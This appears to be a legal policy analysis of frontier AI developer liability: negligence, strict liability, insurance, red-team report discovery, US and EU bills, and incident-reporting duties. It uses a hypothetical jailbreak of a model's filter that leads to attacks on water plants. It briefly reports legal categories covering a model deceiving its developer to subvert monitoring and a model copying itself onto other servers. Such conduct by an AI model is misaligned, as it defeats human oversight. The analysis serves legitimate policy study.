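The owners must also persuade the court that the criminal's choice did not break the legal link between the company's carelessness and the loss. Federal appeals courts rejected claims against the makers of fertilizer used in the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombs, reasoning that the bombers' conduct was too remote from the ordinary sale of fertilizer. In 2003, however, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss negligence claims against airlines and Boeing over the September 11 attacks, because hijacking was among the dangers that airport screening and cockpit doors were supposed to prevent.

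A frontier developer looks more like the airline. A third party's crime usually does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime, and a company that builds a filter against hackers would struggle to argue that it did not expect them. But the comparison is weaker for a developer that publishes weights for general use and has no further contact with the people who download them.

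PYMNTS reported that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have held a developer responsible for a third party's harmful act only if the act was reasonably foreseeable and better design or security could have prevented the harm. The final law has no such test. It only allows a large developer to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

A developer that loses in court may not have to pay all the damages. If a jury assigns 80 percent of the fault to the criminal, some states will let the owners collect the full $1 billion from the developer. Others will limit them to the developer's share, $200 million, and the criminal probably can't pay the rest.

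This uncertainty weakens the incentive to take precautions. In the earlier example, a $2 million filter would prevent an expected loss of $10 million. If victims would win only one case in ten, the company's expected liability without the filter is $1 million, so it saves money by leaving the filter out.

### Strict liability and insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and hold developers strictly liable for the resulting harm.

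Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts look at particular precautions. A jury can decide whether a company should have used a better filter, but it is much less likely to decide that the company should not have released the model because nobody yet knew how to make it safe. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to consider whether to release the model at all, and to fund safety research that no court would have required.

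Strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage that would exceed everything it owns. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million. A company worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Weil proposes charging the company for the large risk when a smaller accident reveals it. If the same weakness has a 10 percent chance of causing a $20 million accident, a court could add $950 million in punitive damages when that accident happens. Ten percent of $950 million is $95 million, which is the part of the expected loss that the company would otherwise not bear.

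Weil's proposal faces legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would have courts or legislatures drop that requirement. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is more than 47 times the compensation. Nobody can estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster well enough to defend such a figure in court. The proposal makes economic sense, but legislatures would probably have to enact it, and even then the constitutional limit might apply.

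Strict liability without the punitive damages is more practical, but courts may not adopt it on their own. They usually reserve it for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and AI use is now common. Courts have also been reluctant to apply it to companies that sell products that others misuse. A legislature could resolve both issues by statute, but plaintiffs would still have to prove causation.

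Opponents also object that developers receive only part of the value their models create. If a model brings its users $5 billion in benefits and its developer $500 million in profit, and strict liability makes the developer pay for $600 million of unavoidable harm, the developer will withdraw a model that does far more good than harm. This objection is serious for everyday harms, such as bad advice, which are numerous and hard to eliminate. It is weaker for a law that covers only catastrophes, because legislators might well want a model off the market if its expected harm from mass-casualty events is large.

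Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. Victims would then have somebody to collect from, and insurers would have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a precedent in nuclear power. It requires the operator of each large US reactor to carry private insurance, currently $500 million, and the operators together to cover further losses up to a total of roughly $16 billion. In return, the act caps their liability.

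AI insurers have very little data to work with, whereas nuclear insurers know how many reactors there are and have decades of operating records. Some AI insurers have been cutting back on coverage, and since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording that excludes harm from generative AI. An insurance mandate would therefore have to start with modest coverage or a government backstop, and modest coverage would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uninsured.

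### Bills that would change what victims can recover

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI is a product. It would create a federal product-liability claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. Individuals, classes, and the US and state attorneys general could sue. Developers could not use contracts to waive their liability, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill would help the water plants' owners establish that they had a claim, but they would still have to prove that a defect in the model caused the damage.

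Anthropic backed an Illinois bill, SB 3261, that would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026). The bill's provisions on catastrophic risk dealt with safety plans and incident reports.

Other bills would protect developers in exchange for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, concerns professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI to serve clients. A developer that published its model's specifications and known limitations would be immune from civil claims over the model's errors, unless it had been reckless or dishonest. The professional would remain responsible to the client. The reasoning is that a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses is better placed than its maker to catch a mistake about a particular patient. This reasoning doesn't apply to a hacker, and the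 bill would not affect the water-plant case. Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act has become law.

Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state would have authorized independent bodies to certify models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Supporters thought this would attract companies into a voluntary system and give them a clearer standard than a jury's idea of reasonableness. The danger is that certifiers would compete for customers and the lenient ones would get the business, while victims would suffer the consequences of bad certificates. The bill did not pass the state senate that year. The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed outside assessors, but it gives legal immunity to the assessor rather than the developer.

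Illinois's SB 3444 went furthest in limiting liability. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also meet these conditions by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

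So the shield would have applied only to the worst disasters. If the attack on the water plants did $900 million in damage, the owners could sue for negligence and perhaps recover all of it, but at $1 billion they would have to prove recklessness and would recover nothing from a developer that was only careless. Tort law normally makes a company pay more when it does more damage, and a legislature has little apparent reason to reverse that where precautions matter most. A better argument for a shield is that one verdict could bankrupt a company that had done everything its regulators wanted. But a cap on damages combined with compulsory insurance, as in nuclear power, would address that concern and still give victims some compensation.

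OpenAI supported SB 3444, which PPC Land described as a shift from opposing restrictive bills to backing a permissive one. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of people his group had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question as he described it left out the bill's conditions, so the figure probably overstates opposition to this bill. Experts who spoke to Fortune thought the bill was unlikely to pass. It went to a committee on February 18 and was still there in April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The frontier law that Governor JB Pritzker signed was SB 315, which does not include SB 3444's liability shield. He signed it on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

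### What a federal law would displace

Levi and colleagues see the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws, which the Trump administration wants Congress to replace with a single standard. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. According to CSIS, an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt such laws. The president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so for now SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down.

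Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. These areas cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law require. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override existing laws, but it is meant to create a uniform standard and would achieve little if these three state laws survived. If the bill did override them, their penalties would no longer apply, although state attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal act instead.

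The section protects every AI developer, including those too small to have duties under the rest of the bill. A state could not require a startup whose model fell below the federal threshold to publish a safety plan, even if the model was dangerous.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, along with rules on AI use, the protection of minors and government purchasing. The bill does not mention tort law, but negligence law is generally applicable, so the ordinary reading is that the water plants' owners could still sue. The immunity for assessors supports this reading, because it covers claims under state law and developers have no similar immunity. Developers could still argue that the bill preempts such suits, because section 9 uses the word "requirement". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the "requirements" preempted by a federal law on medical devices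 included duties under state tort law.

The outcome might depend on how the victims framed their case. A claim that the company should have built a better filter would probably survive, because it has nothing to do with disclosure, auditing or reporting. But a claim that it should have warned the public about its red team's findings comes close to a state rule on disclosing test results, which section 9 expressly covers. The owners could also lose the presumption of negligence based on SB 53, and would then have to persuade a court to accept a breach of the federal act instead.

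Read literally, section 9 would even let a state enact strict liability for AI disasters or revive SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, because neither is a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. It would also let a state pass a liability shield like SB 3444, because a shield imposes no obligation on developers. Adding a sentence that preserves common-law claims, as Anthropic's framework recommends, would remove most of the doubt about ordinary lawsuits. Congress would have to decide separately whether states may write special liability rules for AI.

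## How finding a flaw changes a developer's legal position

If the owners of the damaged water plants sue, both sides will argue about what the developer knew before the attack. Suppose that two weeks before the release, a member of its red team wrote a report on a jailbreak she had found. It got past the filter in 12 of 100 attempts, after which the model took over a simulated water plant without further help. She rated the flaw critical and recommended delaying the release. A product manager answered that engineers would improve the filter later, and the company released the model on schedule. A hundred days later, the criminal used much the same method.

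### From the tester's desk to a lawsuit

A company is negligent only if it failed to guard against a risk it could reasonably foresee. A red-team report documenting the flaw makes it close to hopeless for the developer to argue that nobody in the industry expected a model to behave this way, because courts usually treat what employees learn on the job as something the company knows. The report also gives the jury a measured success rate for the attack to use in the negligence formula, instead of experts' guesses.

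Ignorance would not have been a complete defense, though. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their field and required them to test their products. Without the report, the plants' owners could therefore have called witnesses to say that any competent red team would have found the jailbreak, but the developer would have called its own witnesses, and the owners might have lost. With the report, the owners can show that the developer knew about the jailbreak, so they don't have to prove that it should have known.

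The finding may also oblige the company to fix the flaw or warn people about it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many courts follow, a seller must warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The main considerations are whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people in danger, whether they can act on a warning, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. These rules suit a carmaker better than an AI company, because water plants are not the developer's customers and a detailed public warning would teach criminals the method. The developer could instead warn the plants privately, through their trade association or a government agency, without giving the exact inputs.

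The *Restatement* imposes no general duty to recall a product, since a manufacturer can't easily retrieve a car it sold five years ago. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers provides the service anew every day and can change the filter or suspend the feature, so a court would probably treat its decision to carry on as new conduct. A developer that has published the weights is more like the carmaker.

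Knowing about a flaw can also increase the damages. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, but malice includes despicable conduct with a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a passenger burned in a Ford Pinto, down from the $125 million the jury had awarded. The jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had exposed the weakness of the fuel system and that the company could have corrected it cheaply. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lists lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which a company's failure to disclose a risk was an issue.

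The product manager's reply may hurt the developer more than the finding does. Under California law, a corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it or knew about it in advance, so the owners' lawyers would ask who else read the exchange. If the company had instead delayed the release by a week, added account monitoring and recorded that the success rate fell from 12 percent to 1 percent, the same report could have helped the defense show reasonable care.

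The report may also contradict the company's marketing. Suppose the launch announcement said the filter blocked 99 percent of attempts, when a tester had already measured 88 percent. A company that had never tested its filter might have made the claim carelessly, but one that had this report would struggle to call it an honest mistake. That matters under SB 53, which has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Consumer-protection laws also prohibit deceptive claims, and investors can sue over claims that are knowingly or recklessly deceptive. In 2024 a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission pursue fraud claims against the software company SolarWinds, whose internal assessments allegedly contradicted its online statement about its security practices. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

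The owners would probably obtain the report through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents. The judge could forbid the owners to publish the jailbreak itself. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the report. If it deletes the file to keep it from the owners, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the contents were unfavorable. The hearsay rule won't usually keep the report out of evidence, because an employee's statement about her work counts as the company's own. If an outside researcher had written the report, the owners could still use it to show that the company had notice of the flaw.

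### What the company can keep out of court

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended it to what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, but held that it does not cover the underlying facts. If the tester had written to the general counsel to ask whether the release would be lawful, her email might be privileged, but the owners could still question her under oath about how often the jailbreak worked.

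Most red-team reports don't qualify for attorney-client privilege, because engineers commission them to decide whether a product is ready. A related rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation, but a company would test its model even if nobody were likely to sue. A federal court in Virginia applied this rule narrowly in 2020, when it ordered Capital One to hand over a report on its 2019 data breach. The bank's law firm had engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate, but the court found that the bank would have obtained a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given copies to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

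A developer could improve its chances of keeping test results privileged by having lawyers commission the tests and restricting who sees the results. But the engineers who must fix the flaw need the details, and the claim of privilege weakens as the lawyers share them more widely. The company could also ask testers to report by telephone, which would leave fewer written records for a plaintiff to find but also give the next red team less to build on. Neither method would protect the summaries of risk assessments that SB 53 requires developers to publish.

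Companies have asked courts for a broader protection, the self-critical analysis privilege, which would cover internal reviews so that people are not afraid to write them honestly. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington kept the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews from the family of a dead patient. Few courts have extended it to product safety. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to routine safety reviews held before an accident. The judges reasoned that companies already have good reasons to hold such reviews, such as avoiding lawsuits, and rarely expect them to stay confidential. Many states protect medical peer review by statute, but a frontier developer has no comparable protection for its red-team reports.

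Federal Rule of Evidence 407 protects repairs made after an injury. If the company installs a better filter the day after the attack, the owners can't use the new filter to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise, a company might leave a dangerous product unchanged for fear of seeming to admit fault. The rule has three limits that matter here:

- It covers only measures taken after the injury at issue. If the company tightened the filter after an attack on one plant and a criminal got past it again at another, the second plant could use the earlier repair as evidence.
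- The owners may mention the repair for other purposes. If the developer testifies that no better filter was feasible, they can show that it installed one within a day.
- Many courts exclude the repair but admit the investigation that led to it, so a red-team report written after the attack may still reach the jury.

States have their own rules on whether a repair made after an injury can be used as evidence against the manufacturer. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that California's rule excluding such evidence does not apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a defect unfixed, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence.

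The law protects some repairs and some conversations with lawyers, but very little of the testing itself. The judges in *Dowling* assumed that companies would keep looking for dangers without that protection. Whether an AI developer would do so depends on the liability it would face if it didn't look.

### Whether liability discourages testing

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million to test a model for a flaw that has a 20 percent chance of existing. Fixing the flaw would cost $10 million, and leaving it would cause $100 million of harm on average. If the developer tests and fixes what it finds, it spends $2 million plus 20 percent of $10 million, or $4 million on average. If it doesn't test, the average harm is 20 percent of $100 million, or $20 million. Society is therefore better off by $16 million on average if the developer tests.

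The company compares its own costs, which depend on the liability rule.

| Liability rule | Average cost with testing | Average cost without testing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for flaws the company knew about | $4 million | $0 | No test |
| Strict liability | $4 million | $20 million | Test |
| Negligence, including what the company should have known | $4 million | $20 million | Test |
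| Strict liability, with a 10 percent chance of being held liable | $4 million | $2 million | No test |

When a company is liable only for flaws it knows about, testing can only cost it money. People who say that liability discourages looking for flaws have this rule in mind. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the flaw. If it can spend $4 million to find and fix a flaw that would cause $20 million of harm, it saves $16 million by testing. Negligence also favors testing if courts ask what a reasonable company would have discovered. A reasonable company would spend $4 million to avoid $20 million of harm, so a company that skipped the test would be careless and would owe damages. If the test itself cost $25 million, a reasonable company would skip it and would owe nothing for the flaw it missed.

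*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) worked out the general theory, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). In their summary, strict liability leads people to gather the socially best amount of information, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court examines the decision to investigate as well as the precautions taken, or only the precautions. Negligence rules that require or assume a sensible investigation give the right incentive, but others may lead to too little investigation or too much. A company may investigate too much because meeting the standard of care frees it from liability for any remaining harm, so it can gain by spending more on research than the research is worth to society.

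Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that negligence is the dominant rule. For most AI harms, the decision to test therefore depends on how well courts can judge what a developer should have known. *Borel* points toward the third row of the table. But the plants' owners would have to prove that a reasonable red team would have tried this attack, which is hard when the methods change every few months. In practice, American law probably falls between the first row and the third.

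### When victims rarely win

The fourth row accounts for the difficulty of proving causation and collecting damages. With a 10 percent chance of being held liable, the company expects to pay $2 million if it doesn't test, which is less than the $4 million it would spend on testing and fixing, so strict liability no longer gives it a financial reason to test. The company starts testing only when the chance of liability exceeds 20 percent, because 20 percent of $20 million is $4 million.

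Once the company knows about a flaw, fixing it costs $10 million and leaving it costs $100 million times the chance of liability, so the company fixes the flaw whenever that chance is above 10 percent. If the chance is between 10 and 20 percent, the company would fix a flaw reported to it but would not pay to look for one. Outside researchers who test at their own expense are especially valuable in this range.

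The example so far assumes that the fix removes all the harm, but fixes for jailbreaks usually don't. Suppose the $10 million repair leaves $20 million of the expected harm, and a red-team report in the company's files raises the victims' chance of winning from 10 percent to 60 percent. A company that finds the flaw pays $10 million for the repair and expects to pay another $12 million in damages. Since the chance that the flaw exists is 20 percent, a company that runs the test expects to pay $4.4 million, plus the cost of the test. A company that never looks expects to pay only $2 million, so it would turn down the test even if it were free.

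The worry about liability is most justified in this case, which requires both an incomplete fix and a large difference between how courts treat companies that knew of a flaw and companies that should have known. If juries punished deliberate ignorance as readily as knowledge, the company would expect to pay $12 million without testing and would have good reason to test.

Insurance can have a similar effect. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a cautious person may refuse information about risk even though it is free. Someone who doesn't know how dangerous an activity is can buy insurance at an average price, while someone who investigates may learn that proper precautions and cover will cost much more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this "classification risk". The result applies more directly to a startup that needs a policy to sign customers than to a large technology company, whose shareholders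 can spread their risks. An insurer could reduce the problem by requiring the tests before it offers cover.

When liability is this weak, legislators have reason to require testing, because a regulator can check whether a company ran a test without waiting for a disaster or proving who caused it. But the penalty for skipping the test must exceed what the company saves, which is $2 million in the fourth row. A $1 million fine would not change the company's choice, even if the state caught it every time, unless an injunction or bad publicity brought the total cost above $2 million.

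A mandate also works only for tests that the regulator knows how to describe. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A list of required jailbreaks would go out of date much sooner than a brake test, so a mandate for AI has to address the quality of the search for flaws. Courts can help by treating the required tests as a minimum.

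### Making companies reveal what they find

A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies don't know at first how much harm their products cause, but can pay to find out. Customers bear the harm and buy less when they expect more of it. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers grow suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad results or never tested.

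If disclosure is mandatory, the value of testing to the company is E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), where h is the expected harm from its product and π(h) is its profit when customers know h. The first term is the average profit after testing, and the second is the profit when customers assume average harm. For example, suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of a good result, which would earn it $60 million, and a 20 percent chance of a bad one, which would earn it $10 million. Its average profit after testing is $50 million, so if it would earn $48 million without testing, the test is worth $2 million to it.

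Voluntary disclosure changes the company's profit both with and without testing. If the company tests, it can hide a bad result and still earn, say, $45 million from somewhat suspicious customers, which raises its average profit with testing to $57 million. If it doesn't test, it has no result to disclose and also earns $45 million. The test is therefore worth $12 million. If the test costs $5 million, the company runs it when disclosure is voluntary but not when disclosure is mandatory.

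Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to acquire more. The same holds under negligence, because companies in the model take proper care and so don't pay for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers know they will receive compensation and don't need to study the risks.

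The model fits frontier AI only in part, because most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers, like the plants' owners, rather than customers choosing a product. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets may not care that the AI system can also attack pumps. A bad result costs the developer money mainly because regulators, plaintiffs and large business customers react to it. If they react, a duty to publish still makes testing less attractive, for the same reason as in the model.

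The paper also notes that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should require them to disclose everything, which supports combining a duty to investigate with a duty to disclose. Under SB 53, large developers must publish summaries of their test results but choose the tests themselves, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose a gentler test.

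### The same worry about SB 1047

Some opponents of SB 1047 feared that careful testing would produce evidence against the developer. If a developer found a dangerous ability, recorded it as the bill required and released the model anyway, the state could use that record in a case against the developer.

Under the first version of California's SB 1047, a developer could avoid the main safeguards by making a "positive safety determination", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The developer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability, even after modification. If it had made an error in good faith, it remained in compliance only by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and halting the model until it met the bill's other requirements.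 A developer that had declared its model safe therefore had a reason not to look too hard for flaws afterward. The bill limited this incentive by giving no protection to a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination.

In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described amendments that would remove the exemption for models declared safe in advance. The final bill required developers to assess every covered model, so they could no longer have used such a declaration to avoid the safeguards, and failing to assess a model would itself have broken the law.

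Supporters also replied that the bill added little to existing liability. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that tort law already requires reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and that the bill would have made the standard clearer. The Senate committee cites the section of California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Supporters were right about the standard but understated the change in enforcement. The attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat before anyone was hurt, and the developer's own report would have been the obvious evidence to use. But in the fourth row of the table, testing is worthwhile because enforcement is more reliable.

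The Assembly committee said the required assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow, which suggests that the bill would not have burdened the leading companies much. But a company that tests voluntarily can stop when the results become awkward, and companies might not have tested as hard or written as frankly once the attorney general could ask for the results.

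The duty to assess was the best answer to critics who feared that developers would avoid testing, but the bill enforced it weakly. A developer that skipped its tests would have owed a penalty only if the violation caused harm or imminently threatened it, so a developer reluctant to test would still have had something to gain from not looking for flaws.

### Europe's revised product liability rules

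Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, a developer benefits much less from not knowing about a flaw. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, under a correction that the EU published in May. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

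Suppose the attack on the water plants took place in Europe and a family fell ill from contaminated water. The family would have to prove that the model was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They would not have to prove what the developer knew. Software expressly counts as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer might argue that nobody is entitled to expect a model to resist every jailbreak, and courts have yet to decide how much resistance is enough.

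The developer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". The test is what science made it possible to discover, so having a small red team does not help the developer. The developer would lose this defense because of the red-team report, but would also lose it without the report if another laboratory could have found the jailbreak.

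The defense also becomes harder to use over time. It depends on scientific knowledge at release and for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and control includes the ability to supply updates. If researchers publish a new method of attack a year after release, a developer that still runs the model can't rely on the state of knowledge at launch. It is also liable for defects caused by a lack of safety updates within its control. A developer therefore has a reason to keep testing a model after selling it.

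The family could ask a court to order the developer to disclose its evidence, including the red-team report, after presenting enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective if the developer doesn't produce the evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family can obtain a presumption of defect, causation or both by showing that these are likely. The developer may rebut each presumption.

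American plaintiffs already have broad rights to documents, but the presumptions could make a real difference to whether a developer tests. In the earlier example, the company began to test when the victims' chance of success passed 20 percent. Which types of damage the directive covers may matter just as much, since it excludes property used only for work. If families bore 15 percent of the $20 million in average harm, the developer would expect to pay them $3 million even if they always won, so spending $4 million on testing and fixing would still look too expensive.

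Companies that resell models have a separate reason to ask for test results. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, though not for money the agent loses. A bank that puts its name on an agent built by a frontier developer would be wise to ask for the red team's findings before signing. A developer with no findings to show could lose the sale.

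The directive leaves gaps for businesses and for accidents before release. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which could exclude damage from an experimental model that escapes its test environment. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have since renewed the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. In October, European lawmakers were split over reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, a company whose servers are damaged in another company's safety test must generally rely on national law. If it has to prove fault, what the developer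 had learned from earlier tests will again be important evidence.

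## When a finding or a failed test must be reported

In the water-plant example, a red-teamer found before release that a jailbreak got past the filter in 12 of 100 attempts. Her report could decide a lawsuit, but California, New York and Illinois would not require the company to send it to the government. Their laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", nearly all of which involve harm that has already happened. The FRONTIER Act would widen the category, but not enough to include her jailbreak.

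### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

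The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 use the same list.

Only the item on deception applies before anyone suffers harm. It has an exception for deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often tempt a model to lie to its overseers to learn whether it will, and without the exception, the companies that tested most for deception would file the most reports. The exception doesn't cover other tests, so if a model tricks its monitors during a test of its biology knowledge, the developer may have to report it.

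The item on catastrophic risk can be read in two ways. Suppose a criminal gives the model a single instruction, and the attack on the water plants does $900 million of damage but injures nobody. The company could argue that a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, so none has materialized. The state could answer that the model carried a risk of a billion-dollar attack, and that an attack of that kind took place and caused harm. The company's reading seems more natural. If a person had directed the attack step by step, even $5 billion of damage would probably not count, because the state definitions cover only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

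The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, keeps the four items but removes the injury requirement for weights and loss of control. A developer would have to report an intruder's access to its weights even if the intruder copied nothing. The bill keeps the exception for tests that try to elicit deception. It doesn't define "loss of control", so the term could cover anything from an agent that ignores a stop command for ten seconds to one that copies itself onto another company's servers.

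### When the clock starts

| Text | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
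| FRONTIER Act | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Commerce Department |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's two reporting triggers. Because one is reasonable belief, a company can't postpone its report by prolonging its investigation. Suppose an engineer sees strong signs on March 1 that someone has stolen a model's weights, and investigators confirm the theft on March 12. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would be due on March 4. Under SB 53, if the theft had led to an injury, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on March 12 and had until March 27 to report it.

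Both kinds of reporting deadline depend on what the company actually learns, not on what it should have noticed, so a developer that keeps poor logs may never have to report. Like liability limited to known flaws, these rules give a company a reason not to look for problems.

All four texts set a 24-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to a law enforcement agency or, under the state laws, another suitable authority. But on a literal reading, the deadline applies only once a listed critical safety incident has happened. It wouldn't apply if a developer's staff saw a user with a jailbroken model preparing to poison a city's water tomorrow. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but legislators could easily close this gap.

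The report can be short. California asks for the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer doesn't have to include the inputs that caused the failure, and it may amend the report as it learns more. Members of the public can also file reports in all three states, but the authorities don't have to review those reports.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have similar rules. These summaries could let officials learn of a serious flaw in a model that the company's own engineers use before the flaw causes harm. But the company decides what to assess, and a summary may leave out the detail that would worry an official.

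### European deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these incidents by the resulting harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines. According to Kodama and Chen, its signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15.

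The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyze the root cause, which is far more demanding for a developer than the short statement California requires.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, comes closer to a duty to report flaws. As adopted, it requires manufacturers from September 11, 2026, to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. This requirement doesn't cover flaws that only the company's testers have exploited. The manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days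 after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

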